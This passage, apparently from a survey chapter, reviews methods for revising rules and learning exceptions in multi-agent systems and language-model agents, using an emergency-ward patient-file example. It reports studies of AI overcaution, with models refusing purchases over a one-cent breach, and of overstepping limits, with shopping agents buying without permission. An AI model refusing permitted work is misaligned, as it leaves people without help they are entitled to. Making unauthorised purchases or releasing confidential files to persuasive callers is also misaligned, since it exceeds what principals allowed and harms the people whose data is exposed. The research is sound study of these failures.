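A system can also revise a norm's sanction without changing the norm's wording. *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) simulates a ring road with norms on speed and distance. The city's objectives are short trips and few halted cars. A *Bayesian network*, a model of how the probabilities of variables depend on one another, links the context (traffic density and obstacles), whether drivers obey each norm, and whether the city meets its objectives.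 The system learns the probabilities from monitoring data.

If the city meets its objectives too rarely, the system picks the context in which the city misses them most often. For each norm, the simplest of six strategies then compares the chance of success when drivers obey the norm with the chance when they violate it. If obedience helps, the system looks for fines that reduce violations. If obedience hurts, it looks for fines that allow more violations. It repeats this until the chance of success reaches a level the designer has set.

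The system predicts the effect of a fine from an estimate of what drivers are willing to pay. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, give an example in which 60% of drivers would pay up to 2 to speed, 30% would pay up to 3 and 10% would pay nothing. A fine of 2 leaves up to 90% with a reason to speed, a fine of 3 leaves 30%, and a fine of 4 leaves none. In their simulation, strategies that used such estimates found a suitable fine faster than uninformed search. The method assumes that the estimates are correct and that preferences stay the same, which are strong assumptions when other people built the agents.

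Sanctions are a poor tool for making an exception. If the company lowered the penalty for sending client records, agents would become more willing to help both wards and insurers. Lowering the penalty just for emergencies would work better, but only if the designer had already included emergencies among the context variables. *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a system that revises the norms themselves when enforcing them proves ineffective.

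### Creating norms after collisions

IRON, a system from 2013, starts with no norms at all. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, test it on a simulated junction of two roads. Each car sees three cells, to its left, in front and to its right, and a norm obliges it to stop when those cells have a certain content. After a collision, IRON compares the situation just before with the situation just after and creates a norm to prevent a repeat. It then keeps two scores for each norm:

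- *Effectiveness* measures how rarely cars that apply the norm collide. With the weights used in the experiment, each new value is s/(s + 5c), for s applications without a collision and c with one. Nine safe applications and one collision give 9/14, or 0.64.
- *Necessity* measures how often cars that violate the norm collide. Each new value is 2c/(2c + s), where c and s now count violations with and without a collision. Two collisions in ten violations give 4/12, or 0.33.

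IRON blends each new value with the norm's previous score. When all the specific versions of a norm score well, it replaces them with one general norm. When a general norm scores badly, IRON splits it again and switches off the specific versions that also score badly. This refines the norm, since the remaining versions exclude the cases where stopping was pointless. IRON also keeps inactive norms in memory so, unlike an operator who has overwritten rule 2, it can restore an earlier wording.

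In a typical run in which cars ignored the norms 30% of the time, the first collision came at step 13. IRON added its last norm at step 3,215 and made its last change at step 3,349. By then it had tried 16 norms and reduced them to four, which prevented all collisions as long as cars obeyed. Three cars entered at every step, so about 10,000 had entered before the last change. That many trial cases is acceptable in a simulation, but hardly for requests from emergency wards. Under the four norms, cars needed 27 steps on average for a trip that would take 19 without stops. With traffic lights instead, they needed 46, although these were simple lights that let one lane through at a time.

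One of the four norms made a car stop when another car was driving ahead of it in the same direction. Breaking this norm seldom caused a collision, and its necessity averaged only 0.33, but IRON kept it because the threshold for removal was 0.2. A low threshold makes IRON keep rules that are usually pointless, including bans that need an exception, but a higher one might have made it drop a norm that prevents rare accidents.

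IRON settled on a stable set of norms in all 100 runs at each violation rate up to 50%, less often above that, and never beyond 80%. Morales and colleagues present this as robustness to violations, but IRON also needs violations, because it learns that a norm is unnecessary only when cars break it without harm. The lowest violation rate tested was 10%. DDNR likewise could find the exception only after an agent broke the ban. If a company's agent always obeyed, neither system would get any evidence that a ban is too broad. The simulated cars also break norms at random, so their violations are a fair sample of what happens without the norm, whereas agents that break rules only when they benefit would provide a biased sample.

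Later systems use different criteria for a good set of norms. *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, by Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, presents SIMON, which generalises more than IRON and ends with fewer, simpler norms. Having fewer norms does not necessarily give agents more freedom, because "give way to any approaching car" replaces several narrower duties but restricts drivers just as much. LION therefore aims to constrain agents as little as possible. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, look for norms that self-interested agents would have reason to adopt.

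### Labels for rare cases

All these systems rely on an external standard of success. IRON's designers supply a function that recognises collisions, and DDNR treats its labels as correct. Collisions are easy to detect, but a wrongful refusal can't be identified from the agent's log, where the ward's request of 1 March looks the same as any request the agent properly refused. Someone has to hear from the ward, or find out what happened to the patient, before they can label the refusal.

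Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that labels may depend on user feedback that arrives only every few weeks or months. In that case, automating the revision would shorten the nine days only slightly. They also consider objectives for which the same behaviour gets different labels. Suppose a truck's trip appears ten times in the data, labelled good nine times and bad once because of a traffic jam. A norm forbidding the trip is right once and wrong nine times, so DDNR will tend to permit it.

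That is sensible for trucks, but scoring by accuracy works against exceptions, which are usually rare. If one request in 1,500 comes from an emergency ward and the agent handles all the others correctly, the unrevised ban is 99.93% accurate. A candidate revision that releases the file the ward requested but also wrongly releases two files to insurers would score lower than the old ban. DDNR can use a different measure, such as one that counts a wrongful refusal in an emergency as heavily as a hundred wrongful releases, but the operator would have to choose that weight before the first such refusal was discovered.

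## Experiments on learning exceptions from counterexamples

Once someone has labelled the refusal of 1 March as wrong, a program can try to work out the exception. *Inductive logic programming*, a branch of machine learning, searches for explicit rules that fit a set of examples. The program receives background knowledge B, such as rule 1, which classifies patient files as client records, examples E of right and wrong outcomes, and a *hypothesis space* S of all the rules it may write. It must find a set of rules H from S such that B and H together yield all the right outcomes and none of the wrong ones. Norm revision from behaviour traces works similarly, but only for norms with a condition and a deadline.

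Many systems in this field learn rules without negation, so they cannot express exceptions. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) illustrates the problem with birds that fly and penguins that do not. Given these examples, such a system either lists the flying birds one by one or produces a rule under which penguins fly too. In the same paper's example, FOIL, a 1990 program that allows negation, produces the rule that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. This rule fits all four examples, but it also implies that tables fly.

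A better version says that a bird flies unless it is abnormal, and adds a rule that penguins are abnormal. It relies on *default negation*, which treats "not abnormal" as true whenever the program cannot prove "abnormal". In defeasible logic, by contrast, the narrowed rule 2* needed a proof that there was no emergency. With default negation, an agent that cannot establish an emergency applies the ban.

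### The FOLD method on eight requests

Shakerin and colleagues' algorithm, FOLD, learns a default rule first and then looks for a pattern in its mistakes:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions, such as "refuse every request".
2. Add the condition that best separates the target cases from the others, and repeat while this helps.
3. Make the cases that the rule wrongly covers the new target, and learn a rule for them in the same way. That rule is the exception.
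4. If the exception also covers too much, repeat step 3 on its mistakes.
5. If some of the original target cases remain uncovered, learn another default rule for them.

Suppose the operator has labelled these eight requests:

| Request | Client record | Emergency | Forged credentials | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insurer asks for a patient file | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 2. Employer asks for a patient file | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
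| 3. Supplier asks for a client's contract | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 4. Ward asks for an unconscious patient's file | Yes | Yes | No | Send |
| 5. Another ward asks for an unconscious patient's file | Yes | Yes | No | Send |
| 6. Forger poses as a ward and asks for an unconscious patient's file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| 7. Insurer asks for a price list | No | No | No | Send |
| 8. Ward asks for the opening hours | No | No | No | Send |

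Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, score a condition by how cleanly it sorts the cases. Let a be the number of target cases that meet the condition and b the number of other cases that meet it. Let c be the number of other cases that do not meet it, d the number of target cases that do not, and N the total. The score is

(1/N) · [a log₂(a/(a+b)) + b log₂(b/(a+b)) + c log₂(c/(c+d)) + d log₂(d/(c+d))]

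A perfect separation scores 0, and anything else scores less. The program ignores conditions that sort more than half the cases wrongly. With refusals as the target, "client record" scores −0.69, "forged credentials" −0.86 and "not an emergency" −0.95, so the program picks "client record". It then stops adding conditions, because the rule wrongly covers only two cases and rightly covers four. (In the standard setting, it turns to exceptions once the mistakes number at most half the correct cases.)

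| Step | Target cases | Cases to avoid | Rule so far | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | Refuse requests for client records | 4, 5 |
| Exception | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | Refuse requests for client records, unless there is an emergency | 6 |
| Exception to the exception | 6 | 4, 5 | Refuse requests for client records, unless there is an emergency and the credentials are not forged | None |

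The finished program has three short rules:

- refuse ← client record, not ab1
- ab1 ← emergency, not ab2
- ab2 ← forged credentials

Shakerin and colleagues prove that FOLD always covers every target case and no other. The guarantee is of limited use because FOLD meets it by listing individually any cases in which it finds no pattern. When they add a flying jet with no further information, FOLD learns that birds fly unless abnormal, and that this particular jet flies. An exception listed in this way would not apply to new cases.

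### Accuracy, rule counts and run times

In 2017, Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R, an extension of FOLD for numerical data, with Aleph, a widely used learner. The largest gain came on a set of 125 credit decisions, where FOLD-R learned four rules with exceptions and was 81% accurate, compared with 53% for Aleph. On two data sets where FOLD-R found no exceptions, the two programs were about equally accurate.

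FOLD-R was slow on large data, and Wang and Gupta wrote FOLD-R++ to fix this. Their test on 32,561 census records, in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, shows the difference:

| Method | Accuracy | Rules | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLD-R | 77% | 596 | Over 4 days |
| RIPPER, an older rule learner | 70% | 47 | 60 seconds |
| FOLD-R++ | 84% | 17 | 10 seconds |
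| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 86% | No comparable rule list | 275 seconds |

These scores are now out of date. In *ALBI* (2026), a test published in November, the symbolic learner Popper solved all 30 tasks, which ranged from game rules to small programs. A system in which a language model proposes rules and a checker rejects the bad ones also solved all 30 with each of three language models. Popper averaged 82 seconds, while the language-model versions took between 334 and 1,632 seconds but needed fewer attempts. To make its benchmark of 300 tasks difficult, *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) had to include problems that none of eight systems had solved.

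A learner can therefore usually find a short rule that fits clean examples when the problem is as small as the patient-file case. But none of these tests measures how well a learner revises a rule base that an agent is already using. FOLD-R++ learns its program from scratch each time, so adding one new case can alter rules that the operator did not want to change.

### Searching for the cheapest program

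FOLD-R++ picks the best next condition and never reconsiders. ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) compares whole programs instead. An *answer set* is a collection of conclusions that a program's rules support when read with default negation, and some programs have several. A positive example describes conclusions that at least one answer set must match, and a negative example describes conclusions that none may match. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, define the cost of a program H as

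cost(H) = |H| + the penalties of all examples that H gets wrong

where |H| is the program's length. ILASP guarantees a program with the lowest cost in its hypothesis space. One version starts with no examples, finds the cheapest program, checks it against all the examples and adds one that it gets wrong. It repeats this until no such example remains.

Penalties let ILASP tolerate wrong labels, but they can also make it ignore a real exception. Suppose the program may use "from a ward" and "unconscious patient" as separate conditions, and that past cases rule out an exception based on either one alone. Counting each result and each condition as one, the old rule, "refuse ← client record", has length 2. The version with the exception has length 6:

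- refuse ← client record, not excepted
- excepted ← from a ward, unconscious patient

If each wrongful refusal carries a penalty of 1, ILASP keeps the old rule until the fifth. With a penalty of 5, it adds the exception after the first. For this reason, Law and colleagues recommend higher penalties for rare kinds of example. An infinite penalty forces the program to get a case right. As with DDNR, the operator has to set these weights in advance.

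On two artificial data sets, ILASP stayed well over 90% accurate when 20% of the labels were wrong. This is strong evidence that it tolerates scattered errors. But if an operator mislabels every request from one hospital, the errors form a pattern that a learner may well adopt as a rule.

Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) apply ILASP to Italian criminal law in *XAI-LAW*. They encoded articles of the criminal code by hand, along with about 22 judgments for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest group. From one judgment, ILASP learned that someone who slaps another person causes damage. For the articles on beatings and personal injury, it took 0.24 seconds to choose among 21 candidate rules that the researchers had written, and 550 seconds when it generated 93,996 candidates itself. For some other groups, generating the candidates would have exceeded the available memory.

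The growth occurs because, as *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) points out, h possible conditions give 2ʰ possible rules for a single result. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which conditions an exception may mention, and if they leave out "unconscious patient", no search will find an exception that depends on it. Dovier and colleagues report run times but no accuracy on judgments withheld from the learner, so their results show that the method is feasible but do not establish that the rules it learns are legally correct.

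### Charging for edits to existing rules

*Theory revision* starts from the existing rules and assigns a penalty to each edit. The program may delete a rule, add one, or add or remove a condition, and it searches for the edits that get the examples right with the lowest total penalty.

King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, uses theory revision to repair conflicts between institutions, which are bodies of rules such as a contract, a national law or a human-rights charter. Higher institutions restrict what lower ones may require. When a lower institution's rules lead to a breach of a higher one, King's program searches for the smallest set of additions, deletions and modifications to the lower institution's constitutive rules that restores compliance. King intended this partly to give owners of sensor networks recommendations for redesigning their rules.

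Here the label comes from the higher rules. For example, if a health law required the company to release files in emergencies, a program could use an invented request to find the conflict with rule 2 before any ward had called.

King aims to keep the result close to what the designers intended, but the smallest edit may not have the smallest effect. Deleting rule 1 counts as one edit, and so does adding an emergency exception to rule 2, but the deletion would also release patient files to insurers. Only further examples can prevent such unintended changes in behaviour, because the penalty for edits limits only changes to the text of the rule base.

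### Rules distilled from an agent's failures

Language models can propose rules in ordinary words, without a list of permitted conditions. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, do this for agents that call software tools:

1. They run the agent on training tasks and keep the failures, each with a record of the correct steps.
2. A language model compares the two records and writes an if–then rule that would have prevented the error.
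3. The system keeps the rule only if it improves the agent's performance on the same task.
4. It translates the rules into a fixed vocabulary, then deletes or generalises them as long as this lowers a total cost.
5. When a new task arrives, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions.

The cost in step 4 follows the *minimum description length* principle, which prefers whatever lets one describe the rules and the data together most briefly:

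cost(H) = α · (total length of the rules) − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)]

Here n is the number of recorded failures, k is the number that the rules correct, and α sets the price of length. With Llama 3.2, a small model, the percentage of tasks solved rose on both benchmarks:

| Test | No rules | All proposed rules | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop, random tasks | 26.5 | 27.6 | 31.1 |
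| ToolHop, unfamiliar tools | 35.1 | 42.1 | 43.1 |
| BFCL, random tasks | 50.1 | 54.8 | 56.6 |
| BFCL, unfamiliar tools | 45.0 | 47.6 | 48.5 |

Step 4 cut the rules from 72 to 67 on ToolHop and from 151 to 121 on BFCL. Deleting rules improved accuracy, presumably because some of them fitted only the failure that had prompted them. The rules also helped three other models in five of six comparisons. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the absolute scores are weak evidence about current agents.

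The formula has a flaw that can cause a first exception to be deleted. Its second part has the same value whether the rules correct 10 failures out of 100 or 90. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting no failures would also minimise this part, and they rely on starting from a rule set that performs well, which works only if that set corrects more than half the failures. If there is only one failure, the second part is zero whether or not the rules correct it, so the empty rule set scores lowest. An operator using this method on 10 March would have to protect the new exception from deletion.

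The formula also counts only failures, so a rule that fixes one failure but breaks ten tasks the agent used to complete looks like a pure gain in step 4. The operator would need to rerun tasks that previously succeeded separately.

### One counterexample, many exceptions

Suppose the ward's request had three recorded features: it came from a ward, it concerned an unconscious patient and someone had marked it "urgent". The condition of the exception could be any one of these, any two or all three, which makes seven candidates. All seven would have released the file on 1 March.

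The learners choose among them by criteria unrelated to medicine. FOLD-R++ keeps the first of several equally good conditions, so the order of the columns in the data could determine which one it keeps. ILASP picks the shortest program, and "unless it comes from a ward" is shorter than the exception the operator wants. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) shows the same effect with three coins. After one throw, the shortest explanation is a list of how each coin landed. ILASP learns that a coin lands on either heads or tails only after a second, different throw.

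More data of the usual kind would not help. A thousand ordinary requests from insurers about conscious patients rule out none of the seven candidates, since none of them would release those files. The useful cases resemble the original request in all respects but one:

| Further case | Right decision | Candidates it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A ward urgently asks for a conscious patient's file | Refuse | Ward; urgent; ward and urgent |
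| An insurer urgently asks for an unconscious patient's file | Refuse | Unconscious; unconscious and urgent |
| A ward asks for an unconscious patient's file, not marked urgent | Send | All three features together |

That leaves "from a ward and unconscious", which is the right exception. In general, m features give 2ᵐ − 1 candidates, and m such cases are enough to identify the right one. With ten features, ten cases are enough to identify it among 1,023 candidates. Nine are not always enough, because each yes-or-no label can at best halve the list. An exception with alternatives, such as "a ward or an ambulance crew", needs more cases. No number of cases helps if the data lack the deciding feature.

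Language models face the same problem. Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, gave eleven models 600 problems, each with a default rule and several small invented worlds in which some objects break it. The model had to write one formula that says which objects are exceptional. A solver then tested the formula on those worlds and on five new ones. The results below are for models available between January and March 2026:

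| Model | Valid on the given worlds | Valid on new worlds | Average formula size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 82% | 11 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96% | 81% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98% | 70% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 62% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 25% | 66 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the smallest possible number of exceptions on the given worlds, but it used long formulas that handled the objects in those worlds case by case. In a comparison on shared problems, formulas no longer than the one used to build the problem stayed valid 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer ones.

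A short exception can still be too broad. A formula counts as valid if it excuses every object that breaks the default, even if it also excuses objects that don't. Among formulas that stayed valid, the shorter ones gained 0.95 needless exceptions per new world, and the longer ones 0.52. In the patient-file case, the exception "unless it comes from a ward" would never again hold up an emergency, but it would also release the files of conscious patients.

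Someone must supply the labels that distinguish the candidates. For FOLD-R++, they came from the census, and RIMRULE needed the correct steps for every failed task. In the Italian study, judges supplied the labels and sometimes disagreed. The Court of Cassation treated neck pain as an illness in 2008, while a court in Bari called it mere pain in 2022. *Lex superior* favours the first ruling and *lex posterior* the second, so Dovier and colleagues had the program flag a contradiction.

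For the patient files, the cases can be hypothetical. A program can construct a request for which two candidate exceptions give different results and ask the operator what the agent should do. In ripple-down rules, an older method, an expert similarly identifies the feature that sets a new case apart. The operator could answer ten such questions on 10 March and keep the answers as tests for later changes. Some questions, such as whether an ambulance crew should get the file too, may take longer because the company may not yet have a policy on them.

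## Experiments with language models correcting policies written in plain language

Operators often write an agent's rules in ordinary prose and have a language model interpret them for each request. The model might then recognise an exception that nobody has written down. In the patient-file case, it could have sent the file on 1 March instead of nine days later.

### Refusals over one cent

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, first released in 2025, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) tested whether models make such exceptions. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and a request that breaks it, and varied the size of the breach over six levels. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has asked you to pay no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25. They gave the scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models from 2024 and 2025.

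At $10.01, 92% of the people bought the flour, while the models almost uniformly refused. People also took the size of the breach into account. For a pizza chain with a ten-mile delivery limit, 91% refused an order from 25 miles away, but 60% accepted one from 10.01 miles. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and breach size, and less often than Google's in 48.

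Prompting helped little. When told to judge by consequences, GPT-4o answered that overspending by a cent could upset the friend. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, worked better. The table gives the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points:

| Training examples | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's verdicts | 29.3 | 16.2 |
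| Verdicts with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Verdicts with explanations, from another scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Only the GPT-4o results fit DiSorbo and colleagues' claim that the explanations are critical. Gemini did slightly better with verdicts alone. The GPT-4o comparison is uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected many training sets, leaving four scenarios for verdicts and five for explanations. The last row is stronger evidence, since both models became more flexible in scenarios unlike the one they had trained on.

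However, matching people's refusal rates is a strange goal for an operator. In one scenario, 73% of people accepted the return of a shirt that had arrived torn, even though the policy required shirts to come back in their original condition. A model that matched this rate would refuse about one in four customers with the same torn shirt. An operator wants the same decision every time, and the company should make that decision, not a sample of the public.

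Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get the same flexibility from GPT-4o without training. The prompt makes the model separate the user's goal from the rule, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the results of following and breaking it before deciding. GPT-4o gave the expected answer in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 when Khan only asked the question and 15 when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". Khan set the expected answers, and a gain of three scenarios is weak evidence. In the one scenario it missed, GPT-4o refused to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, and Khan considers that refusal better than the expected answer. The same caution might well have stopped it from helping the emergency ward, because the prompt counts rules with legal or ethical implications as hard constraints, and a ban on sending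 out patient files has both kinds.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models seem no less literal. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. Most developers' newer models broke the moral rule less often than their older ones. Details about the harm prevented, the victims' suffering or their closeness to the decision-maker typically made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which repeats experiments first run on human judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every decision, more often than the judges had.

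Current models handle exceptions that a profession has already documented. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 107 scenarios from medicine, law, finance and national security. The models' recommended actions scored 95.9% for agreement with professional standards. The models seldom missed a valid exception, and even more rarely invoked one that did not apply. But they may have learned these standards in training, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle exceptions that nobody has foreseen.

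Another test in the same study raised the stakes in medical cases, but not enough to allow a doctor to break confidentiality. Ten of the twelve models did worse. Gemma 3 27B, one of the older models, fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. A caller with no right to a patient's file might therefore get it by describing serious harm.

Models can also act too freely. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) examines when shopping agents buy something without asking. On its scale from 0 to 1 for unauthorised purchases, sixteen models scored between 0.39 and 0.87. Giving each model a written policy for the particular user lowered the score by 0.35 on average, but the rate of failing to make authorised purchases rose from 0.15 to 0.36. A written rule can therefore prevent overreach but also cause more wrongful refusals, which is how the patient-file problem began.

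### When the written policy is wrong

Instead of relying on the model to see the exception unaided, an operator can explain the mistake and let a model correct its reading of the policy. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, distinguish the *written policy* from the *required policy*, which is what the organisation actually wants. Each permits or denies every possible action in every situation, and the *policy gap* is the set of cases on which they disagree. An agent in such a case can follow its instructions exactly and still do the wrong thing. Choi and colleagues describe three kinds of gap:

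| Kind of gap | Written policy | Required policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance gives a full refund if the customer cancels for health or weather reasons | Other reasons, such as losing a job, also count |
| Missing exception | A customer may exchange an item only for a different option of the same product | A customer with a defective item may get an identical replacement |
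| False dependency | A customer who complains about a delayed flight *and* wants to change or cancel can get $50 | An eligible customer can get the $50 without changing or cancelling |

The patient-file rule is missing an exception. The cases in the study come from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which some reference answers contradicted the policy document. Others had treated these contradictions as benchmark errors, but Choi and colleagues kept them and treated the reference answers as the required policy. This is a good way to test learning from correction, because a careful reader of the policy would not arrive at those answers, but it doesn't show how often real policies have such gaps.

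Ten *parent tasks* expose the gaps. Each has three *sister tasks*: a simpler version, one with a different customer or item, and a harder one with distractions. The agent works through a stream of tasks in which the sister tasks come directly after their parent:

1. The agent handles a task and looks up relevant entries in a memory, which a model has drafted from the written policy.
2. A trusted developer, testing the agent before deployment, reports whether the outcome was right and explains what should have happened.
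3. A second model reads the conversation and the feedback. It adds an entry, revises one or omits any change.
4. The agent uses the updated memory for the next task.

Each entry covers a particular use of a tool, such as cancelling an insured booking. It states when it applies, what to verify, who is eligible and what to do, along with any insight the written policy lacks. The written policy stays unchanged.

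The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro on airline tasks. "All four" is the estimated chance that four trials of the same task all succeed:

| Feedback | Sister tasks, one trial | Sister tasks, all four | Original tasks, one trial | Original tasks, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Pass or fail only | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Pass or fail with an explanation | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
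| Clarification written by a person | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The explanation made most of the difference, because a bare "fail" does not identify the faulty clause. But the fall from 0.74 to 0.48 is serious for a policy that should treat customers alike. If every sister task had the same 0.74 chance of success, all four trials would succeed only 30% of the time, not 48%, so the agent must have handled some tasks reliably and others erratically. With a person's clarification, the score hardly fell. Getting the wording right seems to improve consistency even more than the average score.

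The original tasks offer a rough check for regressions. Corrections with explanations did not lower the average, though individual cases could still have gotten worse. With only pass or fail results, the rate of success in all four trials dropped from 0.58 to 0.52.

With feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 0.30 to 0.72 on the airline sister tasks, and from 0.09 to 0.40 when all four trials had to succeed. Without feedback, it sometimes gave customers what the written policy denied them, but rarely in all four trials.

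### An insurance rule corrected twice

Choi and colleagues follow the entry for travel insurance through three versions. At first, the agent applied the written policy literally and rejected a customer who wanted to cancel for a reason other than health or weather. After the developer's correction, the second model broadened the entry. The agent then passed the sister tasks, but in task 47 it let an ineligible customer cancel voluntarily. The second model then distinguished unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones, so that the agent refused such customers again but still allowed the exception.

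An exception for every request from an emergency ward would be too broad in the same way. In the experiment, a test task exposed the error before any real customer was involved, but after deployment the first sign would be a wrongful release, which correcting the policy could not undo.

Even the final version may not be right. Choi and colleagues describe the required policy in one place as covering "legitimate unforeseen circumstances" and in another as covering the customer "as long as they state a reason", which would include many voluntary cancellations. In one of the sister tasks, the agent is supposed to accept "change of plans" as a reason. Experienced researchers drafted these statements to remove an ambiguity, but the statements still conflict on the case that prompted the last revision.

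### One-time exceptions and lasting changes

A person who corrects an agent may want the change to apply only once. If a manager says "send this ward the file", the agent should not treat that as permission to send files to every ward from now on. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system for coding agents that distinguishes one-time corrections from lasting ones. It changes a stored preference for short answers if the user says "from now on, be more detailed", but not if the user says "Be detailed this time".

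TellOnce first checks whether a message might contain a correction, then uses the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to. It compares the correction with the existing rules and may keep, revise, replace or split a rule, or add a new one. Every change must be supported by a quotation from the user, and the system removes an existing requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. An exception stays attached to the rule it modifies, much as in a refinement. If the duration or scope remains unclear, the system stores nothing.

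Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions separately on 192 instructions:

| Kind of instruction | Right decision | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to the current task only | Do not store | 48 of 48 |
| Lasting, but unclear when it applies | Wait | 24 of 24 |
| Lasting and clear | Store | 113 of 120 |

The system erred on the side of caution, so a user would sometimes have to repeat a lasting correction. Two judges agreed that it had correctly captured the behaviour, scope and condition for 105 of the 120 lasting instructions. Changing an existing rule was harder. In 16 cases from real correction logs, the system chose the right kind of update 15 times, but chose both the right update and the right rule only 13 times. The errors mostly arose when several rules had similar meanings, such as a ban on sending client records and a reminder about patient files.

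A new version of the rules takes effect only when the user next sends a message. Until then the agent keeps the whole old version, so its guidance and automatic checks always match. The correction can still apply to the current task because the user's current instruction takes precedence over stored rules. This works well in a conversation, but an agent that runs for hours on one instruction would keep refusing wards until the next message, so its operator would need a way to interrupt it.

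Even then, the agent may not follow the new version. In a test on 29 past preferences of one user, six models complied 32% of the time without the rules and 55% when given them. Adding explicit criteria and checking the agent's work against them raised this to 70%. In a larger test, ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in every question without memory and in 39% of questions with TellOnce. Agents can also keep old habits after an update. *Experience Rot* (2026) finds that labelling an agent's memories with the version of a service they come from does little, because agents do not act on the label.

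The larger test used simulated users, each with fixed preferences, who could correct the agent once per question. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation with 790 moments from five researchers' work. The simulation predicted well when a researcher would object, but identified the exact preference behind the objection in only 67% of cases. Zhou and colleagues did not test long periods in which users keep changing their minds.

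PolicyBank and TellOnce also assume that whoever gives feedback has the authority to change the rules. That is reasonable when the feedback comes from a developer or the owner of a coding agent. But the company's agent talks to outsiders, and it must not learn a lasting rule from an insurer who writes "from now on, send us these files".

### Checking a policy written in prose

With a formal rule base, a program can compute which rules yield a ban and whether an exception has removed it. A policy written in prose has no fixed set of consequences to compute, because the result also depends on how the model reads the text, which can vary between runs. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) identifies 65 requests that a DeepSeek model approved in one to three of four decisions. In 34 further decisions on each request, the model still approved 24 of them between a quarter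 and three quarters of the time, so the written rules do not settle what the agent will do with those 24.

Adding a rule can also change how a model applies the others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares how models judge a rule on its own and within a full set of 57. The models found violations less often when they saw the full set. An operator who adds an unrelated rule about encryption therefore cannot assume that the ban on sending files will work as before. Kernel contraction, by contrast, always keeps the rules that play no part in deriving the unwanted ban.

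Explicit wording does not always help. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests eligibility rules with exceptions to exceptions, the structure an operator needs to release files to wards but not to forgers. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected an applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 answered correctly. Having a model review the policy is not reliable either. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, reports that a single review by a language model missed half of the statements that later changes had made wrong.

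The remaining option is to rerun past cases, as *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) does for a bank's document-auditing agent. Each case needs several runs. If a new exception makes the agent decide an old case wrongly one time in four, a single rerun would miss this regression 75% of the time, and ten reruns 6% of the time. Rerunning 10,000 past decisions ten times each takes 100,000 runs after every edit. To check beyond recorded cases, an operator needs rules that a program can analyse. In systems such as *VEPA* (2026), a language model proposes changes to formal rules, and the system rejects any that fail a deterministic check.

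## Experiments with language models writing formal amendments

A language model can also amend the formal rules, while a deterministic program applies them to each request. For the patient-file exception, someone first has to state precisely that emergency wards may have the files of unconscious patients. The model then has to translate that sentence into the language of the rule base. The new rule has to use the same terms as the existing ones, override rule 2 and any reminder such as rule 3, and leave other decisions unchanged.

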